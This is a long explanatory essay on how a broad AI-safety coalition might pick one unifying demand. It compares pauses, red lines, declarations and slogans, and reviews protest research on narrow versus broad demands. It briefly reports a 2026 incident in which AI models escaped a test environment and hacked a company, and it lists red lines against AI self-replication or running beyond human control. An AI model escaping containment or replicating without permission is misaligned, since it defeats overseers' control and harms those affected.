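# Choosing a single unifying demand for a broad AI safety coalition

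## What a unifying demand is and who would have to share it

A unifying demand is a single request that every member of a coalition agrees to make publicly to someone who could grant it. People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have been looking for one since early 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 several coalitions were asking for different things. In late September, more than 60 organisations and experts called for a worldwide stop to the development, deployment and sale of the most capable models, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Stan reported in *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (2026). WeMove Europe's petition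 *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) called for a temporary pause, led by the European Union, until companies could prove their systems safe. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, was collecting names for "a global slowdown through international agreements" through Team Human's *#TeamHuman*. A US group called Irreplaceable had set a date for a walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now".

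All five of these are halts, if "halt" covers any pause, freeze, moratorium or slowdown, and many people could have signed all of them. An official who wanted to satisfy those people would still have had to guess whether they wanted a slower pace or a full stop, whether they wanted a treaty or a European law, and whether they objected to the models already on sale or only to the next ones. Organisers can choose one narrow, concrete request or a broad principle that more people will endorse. They can also choose to have several demands, or none.

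### Demand, principle, platform, frame

An important part of the definition is that someone could grant the request. The September signatories, whose text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), ask governments to impose a moratorium. This is a demand because a government can impose one or refuse, and everyone will know which it did.

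The central conviction of *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration hosted by the campaign group Ekō, is that "artificial intelligence should serve humanity, not the reverse". That is a principle, a shared statement of values or concern that nobody could grant or refuse. The head of any AI company could sign it without changing any plans. The declaration also contains a platform, a list of demands that members endorse together: an off-switch for powerful systems, independent oversight, honesty about what systems can do, and a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Any of these could become a unifying demand if a coalition chose it and took it to a particular legislature.

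A frame is a campaign's account of what is wrong and who is to blame. On the sign-up page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable's organisers blame chief executives who, they say, take people's work, destroy jobs and wreck the climate while gambling with everyone's lives. In AI executives' frame, companies push each other forward and can only slow down together. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the executives' proposals as depending on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation. Both frames lead to a call to slow down. A broad AI coalition would almost certainly be what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why.

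Demands vary in specificity (how easily an outsider could check whether someone has met them), scope (how many issues and people they cover) and intensity (how much change they require, from a small adjustment to a ban). A demand for a halt also needs to specify what must be true before the halt ends.

Nearly every proposal refers to frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Because those models keep changing, campaigners have to specify which ones they mean. The open letter of March 2023, which Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) covered, drew the line at models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The September 2026 signatories draw it at advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm.

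Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has announced such a system, so a ban would forbid something companies are trying to build, whereas a halt on frontier AI would apply to models they already have.

### Who would have to agree

Several writers have sorted the people involved into groups. *AI Factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide that Kate Gage revises as positions shift, divides American AI politics into six factions, including the pro-industry "Tech Right". Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* identifies three. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen discloses a job at a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, itself a major player in AI politics. All such groupings simplify, including the one below, which covers only people who might plausibly join a coalition for restraint.

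**Existential-risk groups**, such as the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and PauseAI, are mainly concerned that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. They blame a race among a handful of companies whose staff do not fully understand what they are building, and they want governments to slow or stop it. They differ on how far to go. Gage separates Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who would shut down advanced AI development entirely, from Coefficient Giving and the AI company Anthropic. Some people in the field regard Anthropic as the field's best hope, while others consider it a hypocrite.

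**Present-harm groups** start from the harm AI does now. The September signatories list mass fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. They blame companies that fought binding regulation and governments that kept discussing it, and they want liability for firms and executives, independent certification and strict limits in sensitive sectors. This camp overlaps with the existential-risk camp. The same signatories cite experts' warnings of an existential threat, and Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, addressed both existing harms and existential risk in one open letter. Present-harm groups also disagree over remedies. Gage notes that some child-safety groups want laws requiring websites to check users' ages, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation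 and other civil-liberties groups regard those checks as an ID checkpoint on the internet.

**Labour** fears lost jobs and the unpaid use of members' work. It mostly blames employers and technology companies, but unions want different things. Screen actors and Hollywood writers are fighting for consent and payment when companies train models on their work. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring, and resist talk of a moratorium. According to Gage, the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not united these unions behind a single position on AI. Even so, the federation's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

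**Faith and family groups** also endorsed that declaration, including the parents' group Parents RISE!, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The worry closest to them is the one in the declaration that Ekō hosts, that AI damages childhood, family, faith and community by replacing caregivers, counsellors and companions. That text blames companies racing to replace people and calls for technology that stays under human control and strengthens families.

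**Environmental groups** are concerned about the climate cost of building data centres, the warehouses of computers in which companies train and run their AI models. The Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders and Food & Water Watch were partners in the October walkout. For these groups, the companies are the obvious culprits and the natural demand is to stop building. That demand has a ready audience. In a summer 2026 survey of 1,320 people cited by Gage, 61 per cent of voters opposed a data centre near their home and 14 per cent supported one. But people who object to a building down the road need not care about superintelligence, and some of the progressive campaigners Gage describes think it is a mistake to tie AI regulation to the fight over data centres.

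**Populists on the left and right** object to a small number of very rich men holding power over AI. Sanders talks about tens of millions of lost jobs. Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, wants executive action because he thinks Congress is too slow. The two spoke at the same Future of Life Institute event in September 2026, and both called for stronger oversight. They would struggle to write a joint statement about China, since Sanders wants the treaty with China and Bannon wants to cut it off from American-made chips.

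**AI company staff** stand out on this list because they work for the firms that everyone else on it blames. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. That same week in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, a former employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Days later, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The signatories of the September statement were unimpressed, writing that the companies return to accelerated development after each warning. They suspect co-optation, in which an opponent or ally adopts a demand's language but drops its substance. Industry money already funds campaigns for restraint too. Gage lists Anthropic, with $20 million,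 as the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, which backs AI guardrails in elections.

These groups define "safety" differently. In Gage's glossary, it means preventing extinction to one faction, preventing bias and discrimination to another, and protecting children to Trump's base, while the pro-industry right sees it as an excuse for established firms to write the rules. A coalition that united around "safe AI" would agree on the term but not on its meaning.

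### What a single demand buys and what it costs

Most members of a mass coalition never meet, so they can act together only if they already know what they are asking for, and a short request spreads more easily than a negotiated text. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) draws this lesson from the movement for a nuclear weapons freeze in the 1980s. Randall Forsberg, the defence analyst who wrote the movement's founding call, thought that most people avoided campaigns about single weapons because the arguments were technical and quantitative, but would back a simple halt by both superpowers. The freeze did win support from both retired admirals and radical pacifists. Lovely is arguing for an AI freeze and chose a movement that suits the argument. The example is good evidence that a simple request can unite very different people, but weaker evidence that they will get what they ask for.

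A single demand also helps the person being asked to meet it. A senator who is considering giving way wants to know that the pressure will ease afterwards, but granting one of ten demands can still leave nine angry constituencies. A coalition that asks only for agreement with a principle lets the senator agree without doing anything.

The clearest AI case so far is the 2025 fight over state laws, when the pro-industry side tried to use a federal budget bill to block states from regulating AI. Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley all opposed the attempt, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opponents didn't have to agree on whether the danger was extinction, deepfakes or censorship, because they only had to support one amendment. This is a weaker precedent than it looks, because blocking a change is usually easier than winning one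 and the victory did not last long in practice. That December, a presidential order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

Without an agreed demand, each coalition member must decide alone whether a political response is good enough. In September 2026, world leaders at the UN called for pacing, coordination and capacity-building on AI. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, replied for the Future of Life Institute that the calls were welcome but that practical solutions were needed. Another group could reasonably have called the same response a win or a betrayal.

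A single demand first disadvantages the people whose concerns it leaves out. A halt on training new models does nothing for a writer whose books were already used to train existing ones, or for a job applicant who loses out because of a biased screening tool now in use. A moratorium on data centres would take work from the building trades. These members can still march for somebody else's issue, but they may reasonably ask when the coalition will take up theirs.

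A coalition can also get stuck with the wrong demand. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. No leading lab paused, and within about two years people could download free models that outperformed the original GPT-4. A coalition that had built its name on that threshold would now be asking for a halt to models that run on home computers.

The September signatories tried to avoid leaving members out by asking for one moratorium with five conditions for ending it, ranging from containment and shutdown mechanisms to human rights and environmental checks. The conditions are in effect a platform in which a digital-rights group and an environmental group can each find their issue, but they also make the moratorium much harder to end and give opponents five more things to dispute.

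Some potential members may not want a single demand. The progressive populists in Gage's guide treat job loss, deepfakes and surveillance as legitimate concerns and also as ways to organise people around the concentration of wealth and power. A pause would not change who owns the AI companies, so anyone who sees ownership as the problem has good reason to prefer a platform of several demands, or a loose alliance that shares a principle and lets each member make its own demand.

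### Chronology

- **March 2023:** Elon Musk and others sign an open letter for a six-month moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from the budget bill.
- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
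- **December 2025:** A presidential order creates a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- **March 2026:** Union, faith, family and existential-risk groups endorse the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
- **August 2026:** WeMove Europe petitions EU institutions for a temporary pause.
- **Early September 2026:** Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
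- **7 September 2026:** Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports Türk's appeal to the Human Rights Council.
- **8 September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning.
- **12 September 2026:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urges companies to "pace the frontier", and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman back him, according to AFP's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).
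- **15 September 2026:** Sanders and Bannon speak at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.
- **16 September 2026:** Senator Elizabeth Warren backs a pause on advanced AI.
- **29 September 2026:** Civil society organisations issue their joint call for a global moratorium on frontier AI.
- **20 October 2026:** The date that Irreplaceable and its partners set for a national walkout to freeze AI.

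## Listing the candidate demands and telling them apart

People who argue about whether an AI coalition's demand should be "narrow" or "broad" often mean different things by those words. One organiser calls a demand narrow because it fits on a placard, another because it would change very little, and another because it applies in only one country. "Freeze AI Now", the slogan of the October 2026 walkout, is narrow enough to fit on a placard but very broad in how much it would change.

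### Six choices inside "narrow or broad"

Political scientists who study protest separate two of these meanings. They define a protest's scope by its intensity, or how much change it seeks, and its extensiveness, or how many people the change would affect. Protesters who want one corrupt politician out of office are asking for less intense change than protesters who want the whole political class gone. A food subsidy is a fairly small policy change that affects a great many people. The same grievance can lead to demands that differ in both intensity and extensiveness, since people who are angry about health care can ask for a better local clinic or for a large transfer of wealth across the whole country.

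Parents who worry about chatbots could likewise ask one company to close its companion app to children, or ask for a law that stops any company from selling artificial companions to anyone. AI demands also differ in how many issues they cover, so scope has to include the number of issues as well as the number of people, and intensity is best treated separately.

A demand's specificity doesn't determine how much it would change. "No AI system may be a legal person" and "Build no more data centres" are both easy to check, but the first would change little today and the second would change a great deal. "AI should serve humanity" is so vague that it could require a large change, a small one or none.

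Campaigners also choose whom to ask. A company can agree quickly, but it can later change its mind, and its rivals don't have to follow. A legislature can compel every firm in its territory. If a demand isn't addressed to anyone, people can support it without committing to do anything.

The demands also differ in how many countries they bind. The European Union could grant WeMove Europe's pause by itself, but critics could object that American and Chinese labs would carry on regardless. A treaty would meet that objection, but no single official could agree to it, and each government could blame the others for the delay.

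Finally, a halt can end on a fixed date, when someone proves that AI is safe, when the public agrees, or never. Companies can wait out a fixed date. With proof of safety, a lot depends on who judges the proof. If nobody can meet the exit condition, the halt is a ban in practice.

### Two texts from 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 looks like the most specific of the well-known AI demands. Its signatories asked every AI lab to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought its demands were too weak.

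The letter set a clear minimum of six months for the pause, but its threshold, systems more powerful than GPT-4, was unclear. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the amount of computing used to train it, so outsiders had no agreed way to tell whether a new system was more powerful, especially before it was trained. The labs were supposed to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with outside experts, but the letter contained no test for whether those protocols were good enough to end the pause.

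Further down, the letter listed demands that few people remember: new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

No leading lab paused. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so his company could arguably have complied without changing its plans. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Some of the letter's forgotten demands did better. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and told officials to produce guidance on watermarking. Nobody can show that the letter caused this, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

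The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 is a 22-word sentence that calls reducing the risk a global priority. It is a principle, because it doesn't ask anyone to do anything in particular. It attracted people who had not signed the pause letter, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and by that standard the statement worked. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address that September and went on to propose an international panel on AI. The executives who signed it kept training larger models, which the statement did not rule out.

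### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 at the start of the UN General Assembly's annual session, was an attempt to match the breadth of the extinction statement while also making a demand. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. A red line here means a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances.

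More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed the call at its launch, and by July 2026 it had the support of over 300 people and 90 organisations. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis signed. Signatories from inside the industry include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The organisations include PauseAI and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large models.

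The demand sets a specific deadline but leaves its content almost entirely open. The campaign gives ten sample red lines and endorses none of them, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. Six are about what people do with AI, such as handing it nuclear launch decisions, running mass surveillance or manipulating children. The other four are about what the systems can do, such as copying themselves without permission or continuing to run after people have lost control of them. Groups focused on present harms and groups focused on existential risk can each find their own concern in the list without having to endorse anyone else's.

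This makes the call easy to sign but its success hard to judge. On 1 January 2027 anyone will be able to check whether an agreement exists, but the signatories could still disagree about whether it is the one they wanted. For example, the United States and China already accept that humans should control nuclear weapons. A treaty that added inspections to that one rule would meet most of the call's wording but disappoint most signatories.

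The organisers have some evidence of agreement on content. They held six workshops in five countries in the first six months, and they report that the same six dangers came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But the campaign convened the workshops itself, so the guests were probably already inclined to agree. The six dangers also leave out mass unemployment, which the call's own text mentions and which is the issue a trade union would look for.

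Governments are almost certain to miss the deadline. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, that a UN dialogue in Geneva would define clear ones in July, and that by December the General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them. Even that last step would only start negotiations, which the signatories wanted finished by the deadline.

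The American position has been the main obstacle. At the Delhi summit the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). In September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council against letting international dialogue drift towards global governance.

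The clearest sign of failure came on 23 November, when the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He is unlikely to have given them another year if he expected an agreement by Christmas. A day later, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI.

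AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries agreed that same month to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The agreement doesn't require either government to stop doing anything.

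The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the least that rival states can agree on. Talks on autonomous weapons, one of their ten sample red lines, cast doubt on that argument. The UN-backed talks in Geneva ended in November with two more years of discussion and no firm rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) explains that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status remains open. The talks run by consensus, so one government could hold up all the others.

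The campaign's answer to this problem is that middle powers can go first. It cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the nuclear ban treaty of 2017, which countries concluded without the largest military powers. The comparison only partly works, because a country can give up its own landmines, but one with no frontier lab gives up very little by banning dangerous frontier models. Some middle powers control large markets or, like the Netherlands, are home to firms that make the machines for producing advanced chips. This gives them leverage, but they would have to be willing to use it against the United States.

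The phrase "red lines" has spread without an agreed meaning. Stanciuc reported that when Volker Türk called for red lines in September, he complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI. In a 2026 speech published by the United Nations, Guterres used the phrase for the rule that humans must make the decisions in justice, health care and policing. Both men use the term correctly, but a researcher who signed because of self-replicating AI meant something else.

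### A platform of 33 principles

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is the clearest example of a platform in AI politics. The Future of Life Institute helped coordinate it. The text is dated New Orleans, 26–28 January 2026, and was launched publicly in early March. By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

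The declaration groups its 33 principles under five headings. Each heading includes some clauses that an inspector or a court could apply and others that are closer to hopes.

| Heading | Principles | A clause that is fairly easy to check | A clause that is hard to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | Operators can promptly shut down powerful systems | Humanity stays in control |
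| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI companies | AI development creates authentic value |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | Labels on AI content that people could take for human work | AI does not displace family, friendship or faith |
| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI | AI empowers its users |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for certain harms | Companies have no undue influence over the rules |

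The demands vary as much in intensity as in specificity. Labelling is a modest consumer rule, while the conditional ban on superintelligence, listed near the off-switch under the first heading, is one of the largest demands in circulation.

Signatories don't have to accept all of this, since the version that the Future of Life Institute published says they agree with the "spirit" of the principles. In a separate statement, the AFL-CIO's technology institute backed that spirit and the need for the five headings, and added eight policies of its own, starting with stronger labour rights and collective bargaining. It also objected to the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, which the declaration does not address. Suleyman had announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft four months before the launch. He could sign a declaration that includes a superintelligence ban by agreeing with its spirit,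 but it's hard to believe that he and Bengio would have written the same law.

In the campaign's own poll of 1,004 likely voters, 73 per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72 per cent wanted companies to be legally responsible for harms, and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Because these results are so close, and the campaign published the poll to support its case, organisers would have to choose a lead demand from the principles on other grounds.

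Nobody can say whether the declaration has succeeded, because it has no deadline and most of its clauses don't name anyone who could grant them. It has led to more campaigning. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) invites the public to sign and promises that the declaration's backers will deliver the result to policymakers and company executives around the world. The short pledge on one of the sign-up pages, *Say No To Reckless AI*, asks governments and companies to protect people's jobs, relationships and dignity, hold AI firms accountable, and invest in beneficial technology. It omits the labels, the off-switch and the superintelligence ban. Ekō needed a short text and reduced the platform to a principle, though it could have picked one of the checkable clauses.

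The Pro-Human AI Coalition came later than the declaration and is easy to confuse with it. The coalition is an organisation with more than 50 member groups on four continents, a chief executive and a steering committee, whereas the declaration is a text that people sign. Their backers overlap. The coalition's founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty endorsed the declaration. Another coalition member, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, endorsed it too.

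The coalition's public programme has five areas of work: coordinating policy, designing safer and more open AI systems, bringing together countries other than the United States and China, testing messages, and shaping markets. The members plan to do this work themselves, and a government couldn't grant or refuse it. The coalition therefore has a shared outlook and a staff but no unifying demand, which may suit members who want to cooperate on policy without campaigning under one slogan.

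### "Slow down AI"

The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in 2023, took a different approach in 2026. The campaign page for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* reads, "We demand one thing: slow down AI." The statement that people sign specifies a global slowdown.

The campaign's leaders are video creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined, including the engineer and entertainer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. They give different reasons for signing. Lindsay Nikole cites the environment and the loss of critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos cites misinformation. The creator of Joseph's Machines cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company. A single short request made it possible for these people, most of whom don't work in politics, to agree on what to ask for without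 agreeing on why.

The long plan behind the one demand would have governments track and guard the specialised chips that frontier AI depends on, much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. The United States, China and other major countries would agree to slow down together, and a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they did. Team Human also joins the October 2025 call not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents. The creators' followers can sign the statement without reading any of this, and the statement does not specify how much AI development should slow.

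The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026, and the form asks for a postal code to send each signature to the signer's own representative. This partly settles whom to ask, since a member of Congress could support negotiations. But neither Congress nor the European Parliament can grant a global slowdown, and the US president, who would have to negotiate one, had just told the UN that he would not rein AI in.

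In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 AI company employees made a more modest demand. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

### The demands side by side

The table compares these texts with the other demands in circulation. Each entry describes the short text or slogan that people sign or chant, because that is what a coalition would have to agree on. Most of the ratings are judgements, and a reader could reasonably rate some demands a step higher or lower.

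| Demand | Specificity | Scope | Intensity | Who is asked | Countries bound | Exit condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Medium: clear length, vague threshold | Training of the most powerful models | Medium: a temporary stop | AI labs, then governments | Any with a leading lab | At least six months, with no test for ending it |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Very low | One risk, affecting everyone | None stated | Nobody | None | None |
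| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025) | High on the date, low on content | Many issues | Depends on the lines chosen | Governments | Many | None, since red lines are meant to last |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Low: no agreed test for superintelligence | One technology, affecting everyone | Very high | Nobody by name | All, by implication | Scientific consensus and public support |
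| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) | From very low to high | Very many issues | From labels to a ban | Companies and governments, mostly unnamed | Unstated | Only for the superintelligence clause |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Low to medium | Automated AI development | Low: the means to slow down | US government | Several | Not needed |
| Team Human (2026) | Low: no speed or threshold | AI in general | High | Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels | Several | None in the statement |
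| Civil-society moratorium (September 2026) | Medium: the threshold is open to dispute | Most capable models, many harms | Very high: ends development, deployment and sale | Governments | All | Five conditions |
| "Freeze AI Now" (October 2026) | Low | AI in general | High | Nobody in the slogan | Unstated | None in the slogan |
| Data-centre moratoriums | High: anyone can see a building site | One industry, often one area | High locally, lower for AI as a whole | Local, state or national governments | One | Often a fixed term |

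A short demand can be very hard to grant. Meeting "Slow down AI" in the form that Team Human wants would take a treaty between rival powers, a system for tracking chips and a new international inspectorate. But a single legislature could pass the labelling clause, one of 33 in the Pro-Human Declaration, in one session. Organisers who want a winnable demand may do better to look inside a long platform than to look for the shortest slogan.

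In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a halt for a stated period, and it has since helped to produce a platform and then a coalition with no single demand. The Center for AI Safety moved in the opposite direction. It began with a principle and now has one demand and a mailing list. Both have gained allies, but neither has yet got a government to slow down a frontier lab.

The six choices also affect one another. A treaty between countries that distrust each other needs something inspectors can count, which is one reason campaigners often focus on chips. Removing the exit condition makes any halt stricter. Widening the scope brings in more members but makes it harder to find an official with the power to grant the whole demand.

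## What studies say about narrow, specific and unified demands

Organisers often advise each other to unite behind one small demand. Social scientists have tested parts of that advice in studies of American reform groups, Nepalese unions, Belgian politicians and residents of South African townships. Most found that protesters who ask for less, or who agree more about what they want, win concessions more often. But the concessions were often small, and some of the best-known results weaken once researchers account for other differences between the groups.

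### Single-issue groups

Much of this research starts from the sociologist William Gamson's book *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson took a random sample of 53 organisations that had challenged somebody powerful in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He measured their success by whether they won acceptance, meaning that the opponent came to treat the group as a legitimate spokesman, and whether they won new advantages, meaning that the people the group fought for got some benefit. According to a textbook chapter, *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, 58 per cent of the groups won one or both. Giugni (1994), in a review of the field with the same title, reports that groups with a single issue did better than groups with several.

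Gamson compared the groups one characteristic at a time, so single-issue groups may have won more for some other reason, such as better organisation or better timing. Many of the 53 groups were trade unions, and one group's victory could have helped or hurt another's chances. But Gamson published the data, so his critics could reanalyse it.

*The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) analysed several group characteristics at once. In Giugni's summary, having specific and limited goals ranked fourth in importance among the five characteristics associated with success, after not trying to displace the opponent, having many allies and avoiding factional splits, and ahead of being willing to use sanctions. In 1992 Frey and colleagues tried three versions of the sample and again found that groups did better if they avoided factions and did not try to displace their opponents. Jack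 Goldstone, whose 1980 reanalysis was much more critical of Gamson, found that a group's organisation and tactics made no difference to whether it won, and argued that national crises mattered far more.

For an AI coalition, the most useful finding is probably that allies ranked above limited goals. Steedly and Foley found that groups with many strong alliances tended to beat groups that fought alone. Of Gamson's groups, 43 per cent formally split, and those groups won less often. If organisers narrow a demand so far that the unions or the environmental groups leave, they may lose more than they gain. The exact ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 53 cases.

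Gamson's result about displacement is harder to apply. A rule on labelling AI content would leave every AI company in business. A permanent ban on frontier AI would end the main activity of some companies, and they would fight it as a threat to their existence. But the government, which would have to grant the ban, would stay in office, so it isn't clear whether the demand counts as displacement in Gamson's sense.

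In a more recent study of protests against nuclear power, Alessandro Piazza and Dan Wang found that protesters won the most concessions when they voiced one common grievance (described in Chupaska 2020, *Successful Protests Require Diversity and Focus*). But protesters with the same grievance can have different demands. People who all object to a reactor may want it closed, moved or inspected more often, and Piazza and Wang's result doesn't show that they would have done better by settling on one of these.

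Wang applied the idea to the 2020 protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, which he thought were powerful because very different people turned out over a single issue. He contrasted them with the 2017 Women's March, where groups brought causes such as climate activism and then fell out. Despite their size, diversity and focus, the Floyd protests did not win their main legislative demands. In 2021, Minneapolis voters rejected a plan to replace their police department, and the federal police reform bill named after Floyd never passed the Senate.

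### Asking for less in Nepal

The most direct evidence that smaller demands win more often comes from Vüllers and Schwarz (2019), in *The Power of Words*. They studied when Nepal's government gave way to protests that organisations had announced but not yet held. From two English-language newspapers, they collected 526 announcements made between 2007 and 2010, during the country's transition from civil war towards democracy. Some of the planned protests covered several districts, and counting each district separately gave 814 observations from 299 organisations.

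Vüllers and Schwarz found that the government made a concession in 51 of the 814 cases, or about 6 per cent. They counted a concession only if it was the stated reason for calling off the protest. They classed 413 of the demands as "minimalist", such as compensation payments or the release of prisoners, and 401 as "maximalist", such as a new federal system drawn along ethnic lines.

They then compared announcements within the same district, allowing for the type of organisation and the tactic it threatened. Minimalist demands were about 6 percentage points more likely to win a concession than maximalist ones, and their odds were a little under three times as high. The 6-point figure comes from a strict model that leaves out protests announced at less than two days' notice, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result is significant when the model includes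 every announcement.

Other factors had larger effects. An announcement by a union raised the chance of a concession by about 8 points, and a highly disruptive tactic, such as a regional or national shutdown, raised it by about 10. Vüllers and Schwarz explain all three results by arguing that a government weighs the trouble a protest would cause against what it would lose by giving way, so it concedes when the threat is believable and it would lose little. Whether the demand was political, economic, social or security-related made no reliable difference.

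By this logic, Irreplaceable's announcement of a national walkout to freeze AI was unlikely to move anyone in advance, because the demand was very large and the organiser was a campaign group, not a union. A coalition following the Nepalese example would look for a modest request that unions cared about enough to strike over, such as requiring companies to get consent before training models on union members' work.

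Vüllers and Schwarz counted a promise as a concession and could not check whether the government kept its promises after the protesters stood down, which is a serious weakness for anyone interested in lasting change. They themselves give setting up a commission of inquiry as an example of an easy response. They also limit their conclusions mainly to countries in political transition. They found no benefit from having more organisations behind an announcement, but 95 per cent of the observations involved just one organisation, so the result is weak evidence about coalitions.

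### Very large demands

Some figures seem to suggest the opposite. *The Pillars of Protest*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo report by Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen, cites success rates that Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan calculated for large campaigns. Campaigns to bring down a regime succeeded 41 per cent of the time, campaigns against a foreign occupation 36 per cent, and campaigns to secede from a country 9 per cent. Few demands are more intense than the removal of a whole regime, yet campaigns for it did far better than Nepal's protesters.

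The two sets of figures don't really conflict, because Chenoweth and Stephan studied campaigns that had already drawn many people, while Vüllers and Schwarz included every threat reported in the newspapers. All three types of campaign also made enormous demands, so comparing them can't show whether a small demand would have done better.

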